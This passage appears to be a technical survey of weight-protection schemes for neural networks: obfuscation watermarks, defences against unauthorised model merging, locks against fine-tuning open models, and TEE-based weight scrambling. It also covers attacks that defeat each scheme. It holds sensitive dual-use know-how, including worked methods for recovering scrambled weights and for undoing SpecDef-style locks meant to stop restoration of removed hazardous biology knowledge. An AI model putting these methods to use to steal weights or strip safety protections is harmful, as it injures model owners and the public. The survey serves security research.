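The thief can merge the whole group without telling its neurons apart, because the fakes cancel out. In the earlier example, the split neurons have incoming weights and biases of (1.5, −0.25, 0.25) and (4.5, −0.75, 0.75). Their biases differ, contrary to what the paper says, and its small trial scales the biases along with the weights. But dividing each list by the size of its bias gives (6, −1, 1) both times, so the two neurons must have the same origin. The merged neuron's outgoing weight is 0.25 × 3,000,020 − 0.75 × 1,000,000 = 5, which is the original weight. If a group contains only deceptive neurons, the sum is zero and the thief can delete the group.

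*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives an algorithm that removes all duplicate and cancelling neurons from a network with one hidden layer, essentially by sorting them. The number of steps is proportional to h log h for h neurons, so a layer of 44 needs a few hundred comparisons. Farrugia-Roberts proves this for networks that use tanh, a smooth activation function, and notes that much of the analysis carries over to other activations and to single layers of larger networks. ReLU networks need only one more step, dividing out each neuron's scale.

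The owner could try to hide the groups by making their members slightly different, which in general does make the search harder. Farrugia-Roberts proves that finding the smallest network close to a given one is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But that result concerns the worst case, and *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) describes how to find approximate duplicates in practice by grouping similar weight vectors. In MimosaNet, the outgoing weights are around a million, so a difference of 0.001 per cent between two halves would change the output as badly as a thief's tampering. The halves must therefore match almost exactly, which makes them easy to group.

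Neurons that are on for every image are a partial exception. They never reach ReLU's cut-off, so the owner can spread a cancellation over several unrelated neurons. But such neurons compute a linear function, so the thief can multiply their incoming and outgoing weights together and start again from the product.

After merging, the thief has the original robust network. He can disguise it with 5 per cent noise, fine-tune it or round its weights to one byte each. He may not even need to merge anything, because Szentannai and colleagues expect the owner to prove the theft by measuring the average distance between the two sets of weights, and reordering the hidden neurons changes that distance without altering any value. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) shows that a thief can also use the owner's own techniques, splitting neurons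 and adding groups that cancel out, so that the owner can no longer read a watermark from the weights.

A better way to recognise a disguised copy is to compare quantities that such rewrites can't change. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) compares products of a transformer's weight matrices. If a thief multiplies one matrix by 2 and the next by ½, their product stays the same.

### Stopping people from merging published models

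Companies often publish a fine-tuned model to show what they can do, under a licence that limits how others may use it. A free-rider can ignore the licence and merge the model with his own. Merging needs no training, only arithmetic on the weights. In the basic method, task arithmetic, the free-rider subtracts the weights of the public model that both companies started from, then adds the differences together:

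merged = pretrained + λ × (difference₁ + difference₂ + …).

If a weight was 2.00 in the pretrained model, 2.01 in a model for reading house numbers and 1.98 in one for recognising cars, the merged weight with λ = 1 is 1.99. The merged model can often do both tasks, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and each weight keeps its role. If the owner shuffles the neurons, the free-rider adds up unrelated weights.

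Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, used this to build the first defence that prevents merging instead of detecting it afterwards. Their method, PaRaMS, reorders the neurons in the fully connected layers, choosing the order that moves the weights as far as possible from the pretrained ones. It also rescales the attention layers. These layers compare words or image patches by multiplying a list of numbers called a query by another called a key. If the owner doubles part of every query and halves the matching part of every key, the products don't change.

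Wei and colleagues merged a protected model for reading house numbers with models for six other image tasks. Accuracy was 7.12 per cent, compared with 84.13 per cent without protection. They then tested a free-rider who knows the method and searches for the reordering and rescaling that bring the protected weights closest to those of the public pretrained model. This restored accuracy to 80.32 per cent. Setting a random tenth of the weights to zero limited the free-rider to 64.35 per cent, but it also reduced the owner's accuracy from 97.46 to 96.33 per cent. A free-rider with suitable unlabelled images could still train a fresh model on the protected model's answers, and merging that model gave 82.27 per cent. Wei and colleagues consider this impractical because it takes more work than fine-tuning a new model.

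*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MergeLock, which changes the attention weights more than PaRaMS does. The owner multiplies the query weights by a secret matrix and the key weights by its inverse, then does the same with the value and output weights. The owner can give approved users the matrices to restore the original weights. The query and key weights were on average 0.3 from the pretrained ones after fine-tuning, 20.1 after PaRaMS and 270.3 after MergeLock. Realigning the models before merging recovered almost all the lost accuracy for PaRaMS, but in most cases only a few points for MergeLock.

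That realignment could only rotate the weights, though, while MergeLock also stretches them. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction and defeated MergeLock. Fine-tuning changes the weights by only a hundredth to a thousandth of their size, so the protected weights are almost the same as the public pretrained weights multiplied by the secret matrix, and the attacker can estimate the matrix by least squares. Suppose two pretrained weights are 2 and 1, fine-tuning changes them to 2.01 and 0.98, and the owner multiplies both by a secret 30, which gives 60.3 and 29.4. The single factor that brings these closest to 2 and 1 is 0.03333, and multiplying by it gives 2.0098 and 0.9799, almost exactly the fine-tuned values. To handle reordered neurons, the attack matches each one to the pretrained neuron it most resembles.

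The attacker doesn't need to know whether the owner used a defence, or which one. Guo and colleagues merged models for eight image tasks, one of them protected, and measured accuracy on the protected task. The table shows averages over the eight tasks.

| Defence | Accuracy after merging | After the attack and merging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23% | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.49% | 66.39% |
| PaRaMS with some weights set to zero | 5.50% | 64.98% |
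| MergeLock | 5.10% | 66.39% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.32% | 60.80% |
| PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier together | 4.16% | 60.66% |
| MergeGuard | 33.97% | 50.56% |
| Anchor-repulsive fine-tuning | 4.63% | 27.42% |

MergeBarrier rotates the attention weights and also replaces the activation functions with approximations. The attack can't reverse this replacement, so the attacker uses the pretrained model's fully connected layers instead and loses about six points. Results were similar on Qwen2-7B, a language model. The attack raised the average score under MergeLock from 2.26 to 49.01, compared with 49.10 without a defence.

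Guo and colleagues also prove that the error in the recovered attention weights never exceeds the change from fine-tuning. This guarantee is weak, because an attacker could meet it just by using the pretrained weights. The measured accuracies are much better evidence that the attack works.

The last two defences in the table act during fine-tuning. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeGuard, which first spreads what the model has learned evenly over its layers. Chen, Tsai and colleagues report a loss of less than 1.5 per cent for the owner. In tests by Guo and colleagues, however, the owner's average accuracy fell from 88.81 to 86.31 per cent, and by more than ten points on one task.

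As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose anchor-repulsive fine-tuning, which pushes the attention weights at least 5 per cent of their size away from the pretrained ones during training, then applies secret matrices as MergeLock does. The least-squares estimate becomes less accurate because the pretrained model is a worse reference. The owner's accuracy is 88.11 per cent, a loss of only 0.7 points. But accuracy after the attack is 27.42 per cent, still far above chance on most of these tasks, and the test uses the same attack that the method was designed to stop. A free-rider can also still train on the model's answers.

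Defences that rewrite finished weights also don't suit every release. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that PaRaMS and MergeLock must rewrite the full set of weights, but many developers publish only an adapter, a small set of extra weights to add to a public model. Wei and colleagues applied their rescaling to adapters, but this gave weaker protection. Merging lowered accuracy on two text tasks only to 52.7 and 61.2 per cent, compared with 21.4 and 35.8 per cent for complete models.

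### Stopping fine-tuning

Other researchers want to publish a model that anyone can run but nobody can easily retrain, for instance to restore dangerous knowledge that the developer removed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called SpecDef, which uses huge and tiny weights much as MimosaNet does.

If fine-tuning should raise a weight from 5 to 6, the owner can replace that weight with two weights in a row, 0.0001 and 50,000, whose product is still 5. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. With a learning rate (the step size of training) of one millionth, one step raises the small weight by 0.05, and the product jumps from 5 to 2,505. To avoid overshooting, the learning rate would have to be below a billionth, but many language models stop learning at rates below a millionth.

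A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers by a factor such as 10,000, then adds an extra layer after each of the five to cancel the increase. The model's scores on standard ability tests changed by at most one point.

Rosati and colleagues tested this defence on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which they had removed hazardous biology knowledge. Without the defence, an attacker restored the knowledge in 20 to 120 training steps, depending on the learning rate. With the defence at a factor of 10,000, training broke down within ten steps at all five learning rates. Smaller factors were less reliable, and at 1,000 an attacker using Muon, a newer training method, still restored the knowledge. Ten earlier defences all failed when the attacker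 tried several learning rates.

An attacker who inspects the model can undo SpecDef, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying each stretched layer by the one that compensates for it gives back the original layer. Even if the owner could hide the compensation, the attacker could add layers to spread the stretch out. Rosati and colleagues prove that replacing each layer with k layers reduces the largest singular value to its k-th root, so four layers turn a stretch of 10,000 into four stretches of 10. The model grows only in proportion to k. They therefore recommend such methods against accidental misuse, not against determined attackers.

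They also tried rounding the weights as an attack, but it immediately destroyed the model. This helps the defence, but it also prevents rightful users from rounding the weights, which many people need to do to run open language models on their own computers.

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* why this kind of rewrite is so easy to reverse. Every known way to change weights without changing the output follows a simple pattern, such as reordering, rescaling or inserting a matrix and its inverse. An attacker can remove an inserted matrix without knowing what it was. He multiplies the two affected matrices and splits the product evenly, which gives the same result whatever matrix the owner inserted. With the weights above, 0.0001 × 50,000 = 5, which he splits into 2.236 × 2.236.

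The owner could instead train the network towards a fragile state that follows no known pattern. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a small digit classifier with 29 settings and three learning rates. Every run either moved the weights too little or changed the network's answers, although a simple rescaling can easily move the weights far enough while keeping the answers the same. The owner has the same difficulty as the attacker because he must use training to find weights that resist it.

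Their own method, DLR-Lock, replaces the fully connected part of each transformer layer with a chain of about 145 thin layers that has roughly the same number of weights, and trains the chain to imitate the original, so the two are not exactly equivalent. Xu and colleagues used imitation to make a network shallower, whereas DLR-Lock uses it to make the network much deeper. The depth matters because someone running the model can discard each intermediate result once the next layer has used it, while someone training it must store these results or recalculate them.

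The protection makes the model less accurate and slower for ordinary users. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the score on a general knowledge test fell from 40.3 to 36.8 per cent, and on easy science questions from 55.9 to 50.7 per cent. On the larger Qwen3-8B, reading long texts took 22 per cent more time, and reading short ones took 2.35 times as long. A chain of 17 layers adds only 2 to 9 per cent to the reading time, but it gives less protection.

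In return, fine-tuning required several times more computation. The locked small model needed 4.8 times as much training text to reach its best result as the unlocked one needed to match it. Including the work of recalculating intermediate results, Sakamoto and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning the locked model took at least 6.4 times as much computation. The locked model never matched the unlocked model's best result, and at the highest learning rate its training failed completely.

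An attacker can remove the lock by training ordinary layers to imitate the chains, which takes about as much computation as locking the model did. He only has to do this once, because he can then publish the unlocked model. If he has enough computing power, he can also ignore the weights and train a new model on the locked one's answers. Sakamoto and colleagues exclude attackers with that much computing power from their definition of a successful lock, because no defence that leaves the model usable could stop them.

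## Can weights be handed out scrambled while the key stays in protected hardware?

A network can run on scrambled weights if a small piece of protected hardware corrects the results, and several systems do this without losing accuracy. But the scrambling has turned out much weaker than its designers hoped. Protected hardware is slow, so it can only make simple corrections, which limits the owner to simple scrambling. In 2026 researchers reversed the scrambling in most of the methods that add little computing time. They usually started from the public model that the owner had fine-tuned, because its weights are close to the secret ones. More thorough scrambling makes the network several times slower.

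### Networks that need a key

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, train a network to work with a key of secret bits held in a special chip. Each neuron depends on one bit. If the bit is 1, the chip reverses the sign of the neuron's weighted sum before the activation function, so a sum of 5 becomes −5 and ReLU outputs 0. Because the network is trained with these reversals, its weights suit only that key. The owner can then publish the weights. Without the key, accuracy fell by 73.22 to 80.17 per cent.

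Every user needs the special chip. The key also hides less than it seems to, because reversing a neuron's total has the same effect as reversing the signs of its incoming weights and bias. A thief already knows the size of every weight and only has to find one sign per neuron.

NNSplitter needs only a trusted execution environment (TEE). It searches automatically for a few influential weights, replaces them with wrong values, and stores their positions and true values in the TEE. Changing 275 of the 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs to 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. An authorised user gets the original network back exactly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested an image transformer with weights altered in this way in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100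 was 1.94 per cent with the altered weights and 90.44 per cent with the true ones.

This scheme is weak because the other 99.998 per cent of the weights are correct, and the wrong ones are fairly easy to find. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes a method from earlier work that sorts all the weights by size. Ordinary trained weights form a smooth curve, and the altered ones show up as clusters. The altered weights are even easier to find if the parent model is public. Suppose three of the parent's weights are 0.021, −0.043 and 0.015, and the released file has 0.022, −0.041 and 0.190. The third is clearly wrong, and the thief can replace it with 0.015, losing only the change fine-tuning made to that weight.

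### Splitting the work between a TEE and a graphics chip

Most later schemes scramble every weight and use split inference, in which the TEE and an ordinary graphics chip share the work of each layer. The TEE scrambles the layer's weights and releases them. The graphics chip multiplies the inputs by the scrambled weights, which is most of the computation, and returns the result. The TEE corrects the result, applies the activation function and continues with the next layer.

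Take two neurons, A and B, with three inputs each. A has the weights (3.1, 3.9, 1.2) and B has (4.0, −2.8, 0.9). The TEE multiplies A's weights by 2 and B's by 5, swaps the neurons and releases (20, −14, 4.5) and (6.2, 7.8, 2.4). For the inputs 1, 2 and 1, the graphics chip returns −3.5 and 24.2. The TEE divides these by 5 and 2 and swaps them back, which gives 12.1 for A and −0.7 for B, the same totals as the original weights give.

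Zhou and colleagues show that seven published schemes use only four kinds of scrambling, alone or combined. In the table, each row of X is one input, and each column of W holds one neuron's weights. The last column gives the number of multiplications or divisions the TEE needs to correct the answers for one input, in a layer that has 768 neurons and takes 768 values per input. Multiplying that input by W in full takes 589,824 multiplications.

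| Scrambling | Released weights | How the TEE corrects the answer | TEE's work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | WΠ, where Π shuffles the columns | Puts the answers back in order | 0 |
| Scaling | WD, where D holds one factor per column | Divides each answer by its factor | 768 |
| Sparse mask | W + S, where S is almost all zeros | Subtracts XS | 5,898 if S changes 1% of the weights |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns each | Subtracts (XA)Bᵀ | 1,536 × r |
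| Dense random mask | W + R, where every entry of R is random | Subtracts XR | 589,824 |

Only the method in the last row is safe, and none of the seven schemes uses it. If the TEE adds an independent random number to every weight, a released value of 7.30 could be 0.02 + 7.28 or −0.05 + 7.35, and nothing else in the file helps a thief tell which. But to correct the answer, the TEE must multiply X by R, which is as large as W. It can't do this in advance because X depends on the user's input. The TEE would then do as much arithmetic as if it had run the layer itself, so using the graphics chip would save nothing.

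Masks with a simple structure require less arithmetic. In a low-rank mask with r = 1, for example, every column receives a multiple of the same list of 768 numbers. The TEE multiplies the input by that list once and reuses the result for all 768 neurons. Attackers later exploited this structure.

Even corrections that need little arithmetic take longer than the computation they follow. Zhou and colleagues built a prototype with a real TEE and timed one block of BERT, a 12-layer language model. Under ArrowCloak, a scheme described below, the block took 923 milliseconds. The graphics chip's work took only 6 milliseconds, while moving data in and out of the TEE took 390, correcting the answers 461 and preparing the scrambled weights 67. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so a better program would be faster, but faster graphics chips would hardly help.

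### What a public parent gives away

Scaling and reordering don't change the direction of a column. A column is a list of one neuron's weights, and its direction is the proportions between them, which stay the same when every weight is multiplied by 5. Fine-tuning changes the proportions only slightly, so each scrambled column still points in almost the same direction as the public column it came from.

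Suppose the public parent of the two neurons above had (3, 4, 1) for A and (4, −3, 1) for B. The thief compares directions with the cosine, which is 1 for lists in exact proportion and near 0 for unrelated ones. The first released column, (20, −14, 4.5), has a cosine of 0.07 with the parent's A and 0.999 with its B. The second has 0.999 with A and 0.07 with B, so he knows that the owner swapped the neurons. He can estimate the scaling factors by comparing lengths. The first released column is 4.87 times as long as the parent's B, so he divides by 4.87 instead of the true factor of 5 and gets weights that are 2.7 per cent too large but in exactly the right proportions. A little training on answers from the device corrects this error.

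Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) called this attack ArrowMatch. In *Game of Arrows*, they showed that five widely used schemes leave directions unchanged. They also proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which scales each column and then adds a different multiple of one shared mask. If w is a column, p its scale, v the shared mask and q the column's own multiple, the owner releases

p·w + q·v

and shuffles the columns. The mask v is itself a random combination of the layer's columns. To correct the answers, the TEE needs only one extra multiplication per input, X times v, besides the scaling and reordering.

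Suppose the shared mask is (0, 0, 1), and the owner adds 900 times the mask to the first released column and −400 times the mask to the second. The columns become (20, −14, 904.5) and (6.2, 7.8, −397.6). The first column now has a cosine of 0.22 with the parent's B and 0.20 with its A, so a thief using ArrowMatch can't tell which neuron it is. In tests by Wang, Dong and colleagues, ArrowMatch did hardly better than the query-only baseline.

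### An argument borrowed from cryptography

Wang, Dong and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. In this problem, the attacker tries to find a secret list of numbers s. He sees many random lists a and, for each one, the remainder when a·s plus a small random error is divided by a fixed number. He could solve for s with ordinary algebra if there were no errors, but nobody knows a fast method that works with them.

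ArrowCloak's equation looks similar. The public weights equal the released weights times an unscrambling matrix, plus the small change from fine-tuning. The released weights correspond to the random lists, the unscrambling matrix to the secret, and the fine-tuning change to the error.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that this resemblance does not prove ArrowCloak is hard to break. For that, its designers would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. They only rewrote their own problem in the notation of Learning with Errors, which can be done with easy problems too.

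The arithmetic is also wrong. The argument relies on turning all the weights into whole numbers by multiplying each matrix by the same large factor and rounding, but this can make a true equation false. With a factor of 10, for example, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 20 × 30 = 60, when 20 × 30 is 600.

The numbers also have the wrong distribution. Learning with Errors requires random lists that are uniform and independent of the errors, but the released weights and the fine-tuning changes both depend on the owner's weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues had checked only that the changes follow a bell curve. Liu and colleagues repeated the check and found a bell curve in all 73 protected layers of a BERT model but in only one of 48 in an image model. Their attack recovered both models, so passing the check did not make a model secure.

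### Removing the shared mask

That attack, ArrowRevelio, appeared in August 2026 and relies on every column carrying the same mask. In the example, the released columns (20, −14, 904.5) and (6.2, 7.8, −397.6) differ far more in their third number than in the others. The attacker drops the third number and compares the shortened columns, (20, −14) and (6.2, 7.8), with the first two weights of each parent neuron, (3, 4) and (4, −3). The cosines are again 0.999 for the right matches and 0.03 for the wrong ones.

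A real mask doesn't line up with a single input, so the attacker first has to find its direction. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the direction in which the released columns differ most from one another. This is close to the mask's direction because the mask is a sum of many columns and is much larger than any of them. Liu and colleagues found that the estimate was never off by more than 0.032 degrees. The attack then removes that direction from both the released and the public weights, finds the best one-to-one matching between their columns, and estimates each column's scale.

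ArrowRevelio recovered between 99.92 and 100 per cent of the hidden order in six models, using the released weights and the public parent but no queries or training data. For BERT, this took under 12 seconds. The largest loss of accuracy among the three classifiers was in a rebuilt image classifier, which scored 90.78 per cent on CIFAR-100 against 92.37 for the owner's. The rebuilt BERT, which judged whether film reviews were positive, scored 91.86 per cent against 91.63 for the owner's, and the two gave the same answer on 99.54 per cent of sentences. Two rebuilt image generators did less well, drawing recognisably the same pictures as the originals but with differences in details such as accessories and outlines.

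The losses are small because the attacker misses only what fine-tuning changed in the direction of the mask, which for BERT is one direction out of 768. In the example, a mask of 900 hides the third weight of B, so the attacker can't recover the owner's 0.9 and uses the parent's 1 instead.

The owner can therefore make the attack less useful by adding more shared masks. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT. The table shows how often the rebuilt model agreed with the owner's. It also shows how much arithmetic the TEE needs for its corrections, as a share of the arithmetic it would take to run all the protected multiplications itself.

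| Shared masks per layer | Hidden order recovered | Agreement with the owner's model | TEE's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

This task has only two possible answers, so 48 per cent agreement is about what a coin toss would give. But with 512 masks, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the graphics chip. When it does half as much, the rebuilt model agrees with the owner's on three quarters of the sentences, even before the attacker has trained it on any examples. An attacker with some labelled data could probably improve it.

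### Changing the key makes things worse

Many schemes give the graphics chip freshly scrambled weights every few uses. Collapse, an attack that Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, works by combining several of these versions, which the schemes' designers had assumed would reveal nothing.

The paper begins by showing that mixing the four cheap methods in any order adds little. Suppose the owner shuffles the columns, then scales them, then shuffles again. The result is the same as scaling once, with the factors in a different order, and shuffling once. Similar rules merge the masks, and every combination reduces to

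(W + S + L) D Π,

where S is a sparse mask and L a low-rank one. In this formula each released column still comes from exactly one original column. The sparse mask alters few of its entries, and the low-rank mask alters it only in a few directions.

Each version has its own column shuffle, so the attacker first has to match columns between versions. He takes 32 columns from each of two versions and counts the independent directions the 64 columns span. If each low-rank mask has rank 2 and both sets contain the same 32 neurons, the count is 32 for the neurons plus 4 for the two masks, or 36. If one neuron differs, the count is 37. He swaps columns in and out and uses the count to find which columns match.

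Once the columns are matched, the attacker can separate the masks from the weights, because only the masks change between versions. If the scaling factors were equal, subtracting one version from another would cancel the weights and leave the difference between two masks. The actual calculation uses four versions to work out the factors too, and leaves W + S with scaled columns. The attacker then recovers the original order with ArrowMatch's comparison to the public parent, identifies the sparse mask from entries that differ unusually from the parent, and corrects the rest by training on less than one per cent of the original data.

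Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models, including two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, and four tasks. The table gives the average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

| Scheme | What it uses | Scrambled weights, used as they are | After Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 40.46% | 90.53% |
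| TransLinkGuard | Reordering | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling and reordering | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four methods together | (W + S + L) D Π | 39.69% | 89.97% |

Unprotected weights gave 91.11 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.51 per cent for the query-only baseline, in which the thief trained the public parent on the same small set of data. A thief who attacks any of these schemes therefore gets almost as much as he would from an unprotected file. Each accuracy comes from a single run, and the researchers rebuilt each scheme's weight scrambling instead of attacking the finished systems, but differences of 28 points are too large for either limitation to matter much.

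Zhou and colleagues propose two additions. The first makes every released column a combination of two original columns, such as A + 2B, so no released column has a single counterpart in the parent. The second mixes the rows in the same way, and the TEE changes the inputs to match so that the answers come out right. Against this version, Collapse reached only 62.23 per cent on average, about the same as the query-only baseline. Each block took 903 milliseconds, close to ArrowCloak's 923.

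But the researchers ran Collapse unchanged, with the settings they had used against the old schemes, and they say an attack designed for the new version might do better. ArrowCloak was in the same position in 2025, when it had defeated the one attack it was built to stop. Mixing columns in pairs looks weak on its own, because a layer of 768 neurons has only 294,528 pairs and an attacker could check which pair of public columns best explains each released one. Mixing the rows as well blocks this simple check, but it is unclear how much harder that makes the attack.

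On two of the tasks, the copy did much worse than the baseline. The copied image model, for example, reached 53.40 per cent, compared with 68.44 per cent for a thief who used no stolen weights. Falling below the baseline adds no protection, because a thief who found that the scrambled weights made his copy worse would train the public parent instead.

### Noise that repeats

The attacks so far use the released weights, but a scheme can also leak its secrets through the data that passes between the TEE and the graphics chip. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights so that most of a layer can run without the TEE. At one point in each layer, the TEE must shuffle a list of intermediate numbers to match the next table of weights. An attacker who saw the list before and after would know the shuffle, so the TEE adds random noise before sending the list to the graphics chip. The graphics chip multiplies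 the noisy list by the weights, and the TEE then subtracts the noise times the weights from the result.

If the noise is new each time, the TEE has to calculate that product each time, which is the same problem as with a dense mask. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the delay on LLaMA-3 8B, a mid-sized language model. With new noise for every calculation, the first word of an answer took 187 seconds to appear. A common shortcut reduced this to 3.61 seconds. At start-up, the TEE prepares a small set of noise lists, typically ten, and calculates the product for each. It then makes each new noise list by adding up random multiples of the prepared lists, and finds the new product by adding up the same multiples of the stored products.

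The noise then looks random but follows a pattern. In the extreme case, there is only one stored list. The attacker controls everything outside the TEE, so he can send it a list of zeros. The TEE adds noise, shuffles and returns, say, (4, 2, 4), then (10, 5, 10) on a second try. The shuffled noise is always in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2. He then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (6, 4, 6). Without the 1, the answer would have been (6, 3, 6), so the shuffle must have moved the first number to second place. He repeats this for each position and learns the whole shuffle.

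With ten stored lists of noise, the attacker needs just over ten queries to learn the pattern, then one for each position. Saini and colleagues recovered the secret order in a layer of LLaMA-3 8B with 14,346 queries in 6.2 minutes. For a model with 405 billion weights, it took 101 minutes per layer. The attack always failed when the attacker had fewer noise samples than there were stored lists, and always succeeded once he had enough. Storing more lists only slowed it down. The final copy solved 82.34 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, the same share as the original, and ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

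Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of TransLinkGuard with the shortcut added. Without the shortcut, the model would be safe from this attack but too slow to use. Soter and TSQP, which protect weights by scaling, use a similar shortcut to check that the graphics chip has not tampered with a calculation. The researchers could recognise the hidden test inputs and falsify everything else.

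The TEE could also prepare fresh lists of noise while the device is idle, use each list once and keep the unused ones encrypted in ordinary memory. By the paper's figures, LLaMA-3 8B would need about 2.4 megabytes of noise and more than two seconds of preparation for each word or word-piece. A thousand of them would need 2.4 gigabytes and nearly 40 minutes. The user would not have to wait for this preparation, but the device would still have to do it.

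The same weaknesses recur in MirageNet, which appeared in January 2026. Its method for convolutional networks, ConvShatter, subtracts a random combination of extra kernels from each real kernel, adds decoys and shuffles everything. The TEE keeps the combination and the order. The paper reports that the best stealing attacks then do no better than random guessing. But to save time, one version uses the same combination for every kernel in a layer. If three weights in the same position of three kernels are 5, 2 and 9, and the owner subtracts 3 from each, the released weights are 2, −1 and 6, and the differences between them are unchanged. ArrowCloak also used a single shared mask, but the paper doesn't test ConvShatter against ArrowRevelio, which came out seven months later. ConvShatter also calculates the effect of its input noise once, before release, and subtracts that stored effect from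 every answer. The answers are correct only if the noise is the same each time.

### Keeping everything scrambled

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the constant traffic by keeping the data scrambled between layers. The TEE scrambles the user's input, the graphics chip runs the whole network on scrambled data, and the TEE unscrambles the final answer. The data enters the TEE only twice, however many layers the network has.

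The scheme works because neighbouring masks cancel. Suppose the input is 3 and the weight is 2, so the answer is 6. The TEE first divides the weight by a secret 5 and multiplies it by a secret 4, which gives 1.6. It then multiplies the input by 5 and releases 15. The graphics chip calculates 15 × 1.6 = 24, which is the true answer times 4. The next layer's weight has been divided by 4, which cancels that mask, and the same pattern continues to the last layer. In the real system the secrets are large random matrices instead of single numbers. Each released column mixes all the columns and rows of the original, so the earlier comparisons with a public parent no longer find matches.

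Activation functions are harder, because applying ReLU to a mixture of numbers gives a different result from applying ReLU first and mixing afterwards. Before each ReLU, Amulet changes the mixture into a shuffle, in which every number appears several times, multiplied by different positive factors. A value of −2 might appear as −1 and −6, and a value of 4 as 2 and 12. ReLU turns the first pair into zeros and leaves the second pair unchanged, which is correct for any positive factors. Amulet then changes the shuffle back into a mixture.

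On a laptop with an ordinary graphics chip, the protected networks took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones. They were still eight to nine times faster than running everything in the TEE, and Mao and colleagues measured a speed 1.5 to 3 times that of earlier split schemes. The classifications didn't change. Storage grew by 32 per cent for ResNet-18 and tripled for ResNet-50, from 90 to 266 megabytes. The activation functions need new random material for every use, which took 0.72 seconds to prepare for the smallest GPT-2 model. Mao and colleagues expect the device to do this while idle. A chatbot runs its network once for every word it writes, so it would use up that material quickly.

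Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the released data contains no information about the weights, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an attacker. A later section covers what such a proof has to show. The claim seems too strong in at least two places.

In the activation step, the factors are all positive, so a negative number stays negative, and the share of negative numbers is visible on the graphics chip. Yet the theorem for this step states that the attacker learns nothing about the numbers.

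The other concerns the weights themselves. In a transformer, each attention block adds its output to its own input, so both must carry the same mask N. If W_v and W_o are the weights that prepare the block's values and its output, the graphics chip holds N⁻¹W_vS and S⁻¹W_oN, where S is another secret matrix. An attacker can multiply the two, which cancels S and leaves N⁻¹(W_vW_o)N. This matrix has different entries from W_vW_o but the same eigenvalues (the amounts by which a matrix stretches certain special directions), so the attacker can calculate them exactly. They don't reveal the weights, but they are probably enough to recognise which public model the owner started from, much as *Ghost in the Transformer* recognises disguised copies.

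Neither leak breaks Amulet, and both are far smaller than the leaks in schemes with less overhead. But the paper's security tests only compare the statistics of the scrambled weights with those of the originals and of random numbers. It doesn't report an attempt to steal a model, so Amulet's resistance to an attack designed for it is an open question.

### Whose weights are exposed?

The attacks on released weights work mainly against models fine-tuned from public ones. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2. An attacker who compared the scrambled weights with the public model the owner had fine-tuned recovered the whole hidden order. Using an independently trained GPT-2 of the same size, the attacker recovered 0.09 per cent of it, and the resulting copy scored 51.83 per cent on a task with two possible answers.

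Keeping the parent model's name secret doesn't help the owner, because the sizes of the tables narrow the choice to a few public models and the attacker can try each one. In the GPT-2 test, a simple score for how clearly the columns matched was 0.805 for the true parent and 0.009 for the other model.

Many companies are exposed to these attacks because they fine-tune a public model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. The parent model is free to everyone, so the only thing worth stealing is what the company's private data added, and the attacks recover nearly all of it. A company that trains its own model from scratch and never publishes an early version is much safer from ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and the last stage of Collapse. If one version leaks, though, attackers can use it as the parent for every later model the company fine-tunes from it.

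Reused noise is an exception, because the attack by Saini and colleagues needs no public parent and works equally well on a model trained from scratch. The sorting test shows that the altered weights in NNSplitter may also stand out without a public parent.

Some owners can avoid scrambling altogether, because recent graphics chips for data centres, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, can run a whole network inside their own protected memory. Phones and laptops generally lack such chips, although the TrustZone system that Huang and colleagues describe does much the same with a phone's AI chip. Such hardware is faster than Amulet and safer than the schemes that add little computation. Without it, an owner who has fine-tuned a public model must choose between a model that takes several times as long to run and weights that a determined customer can probably recover.

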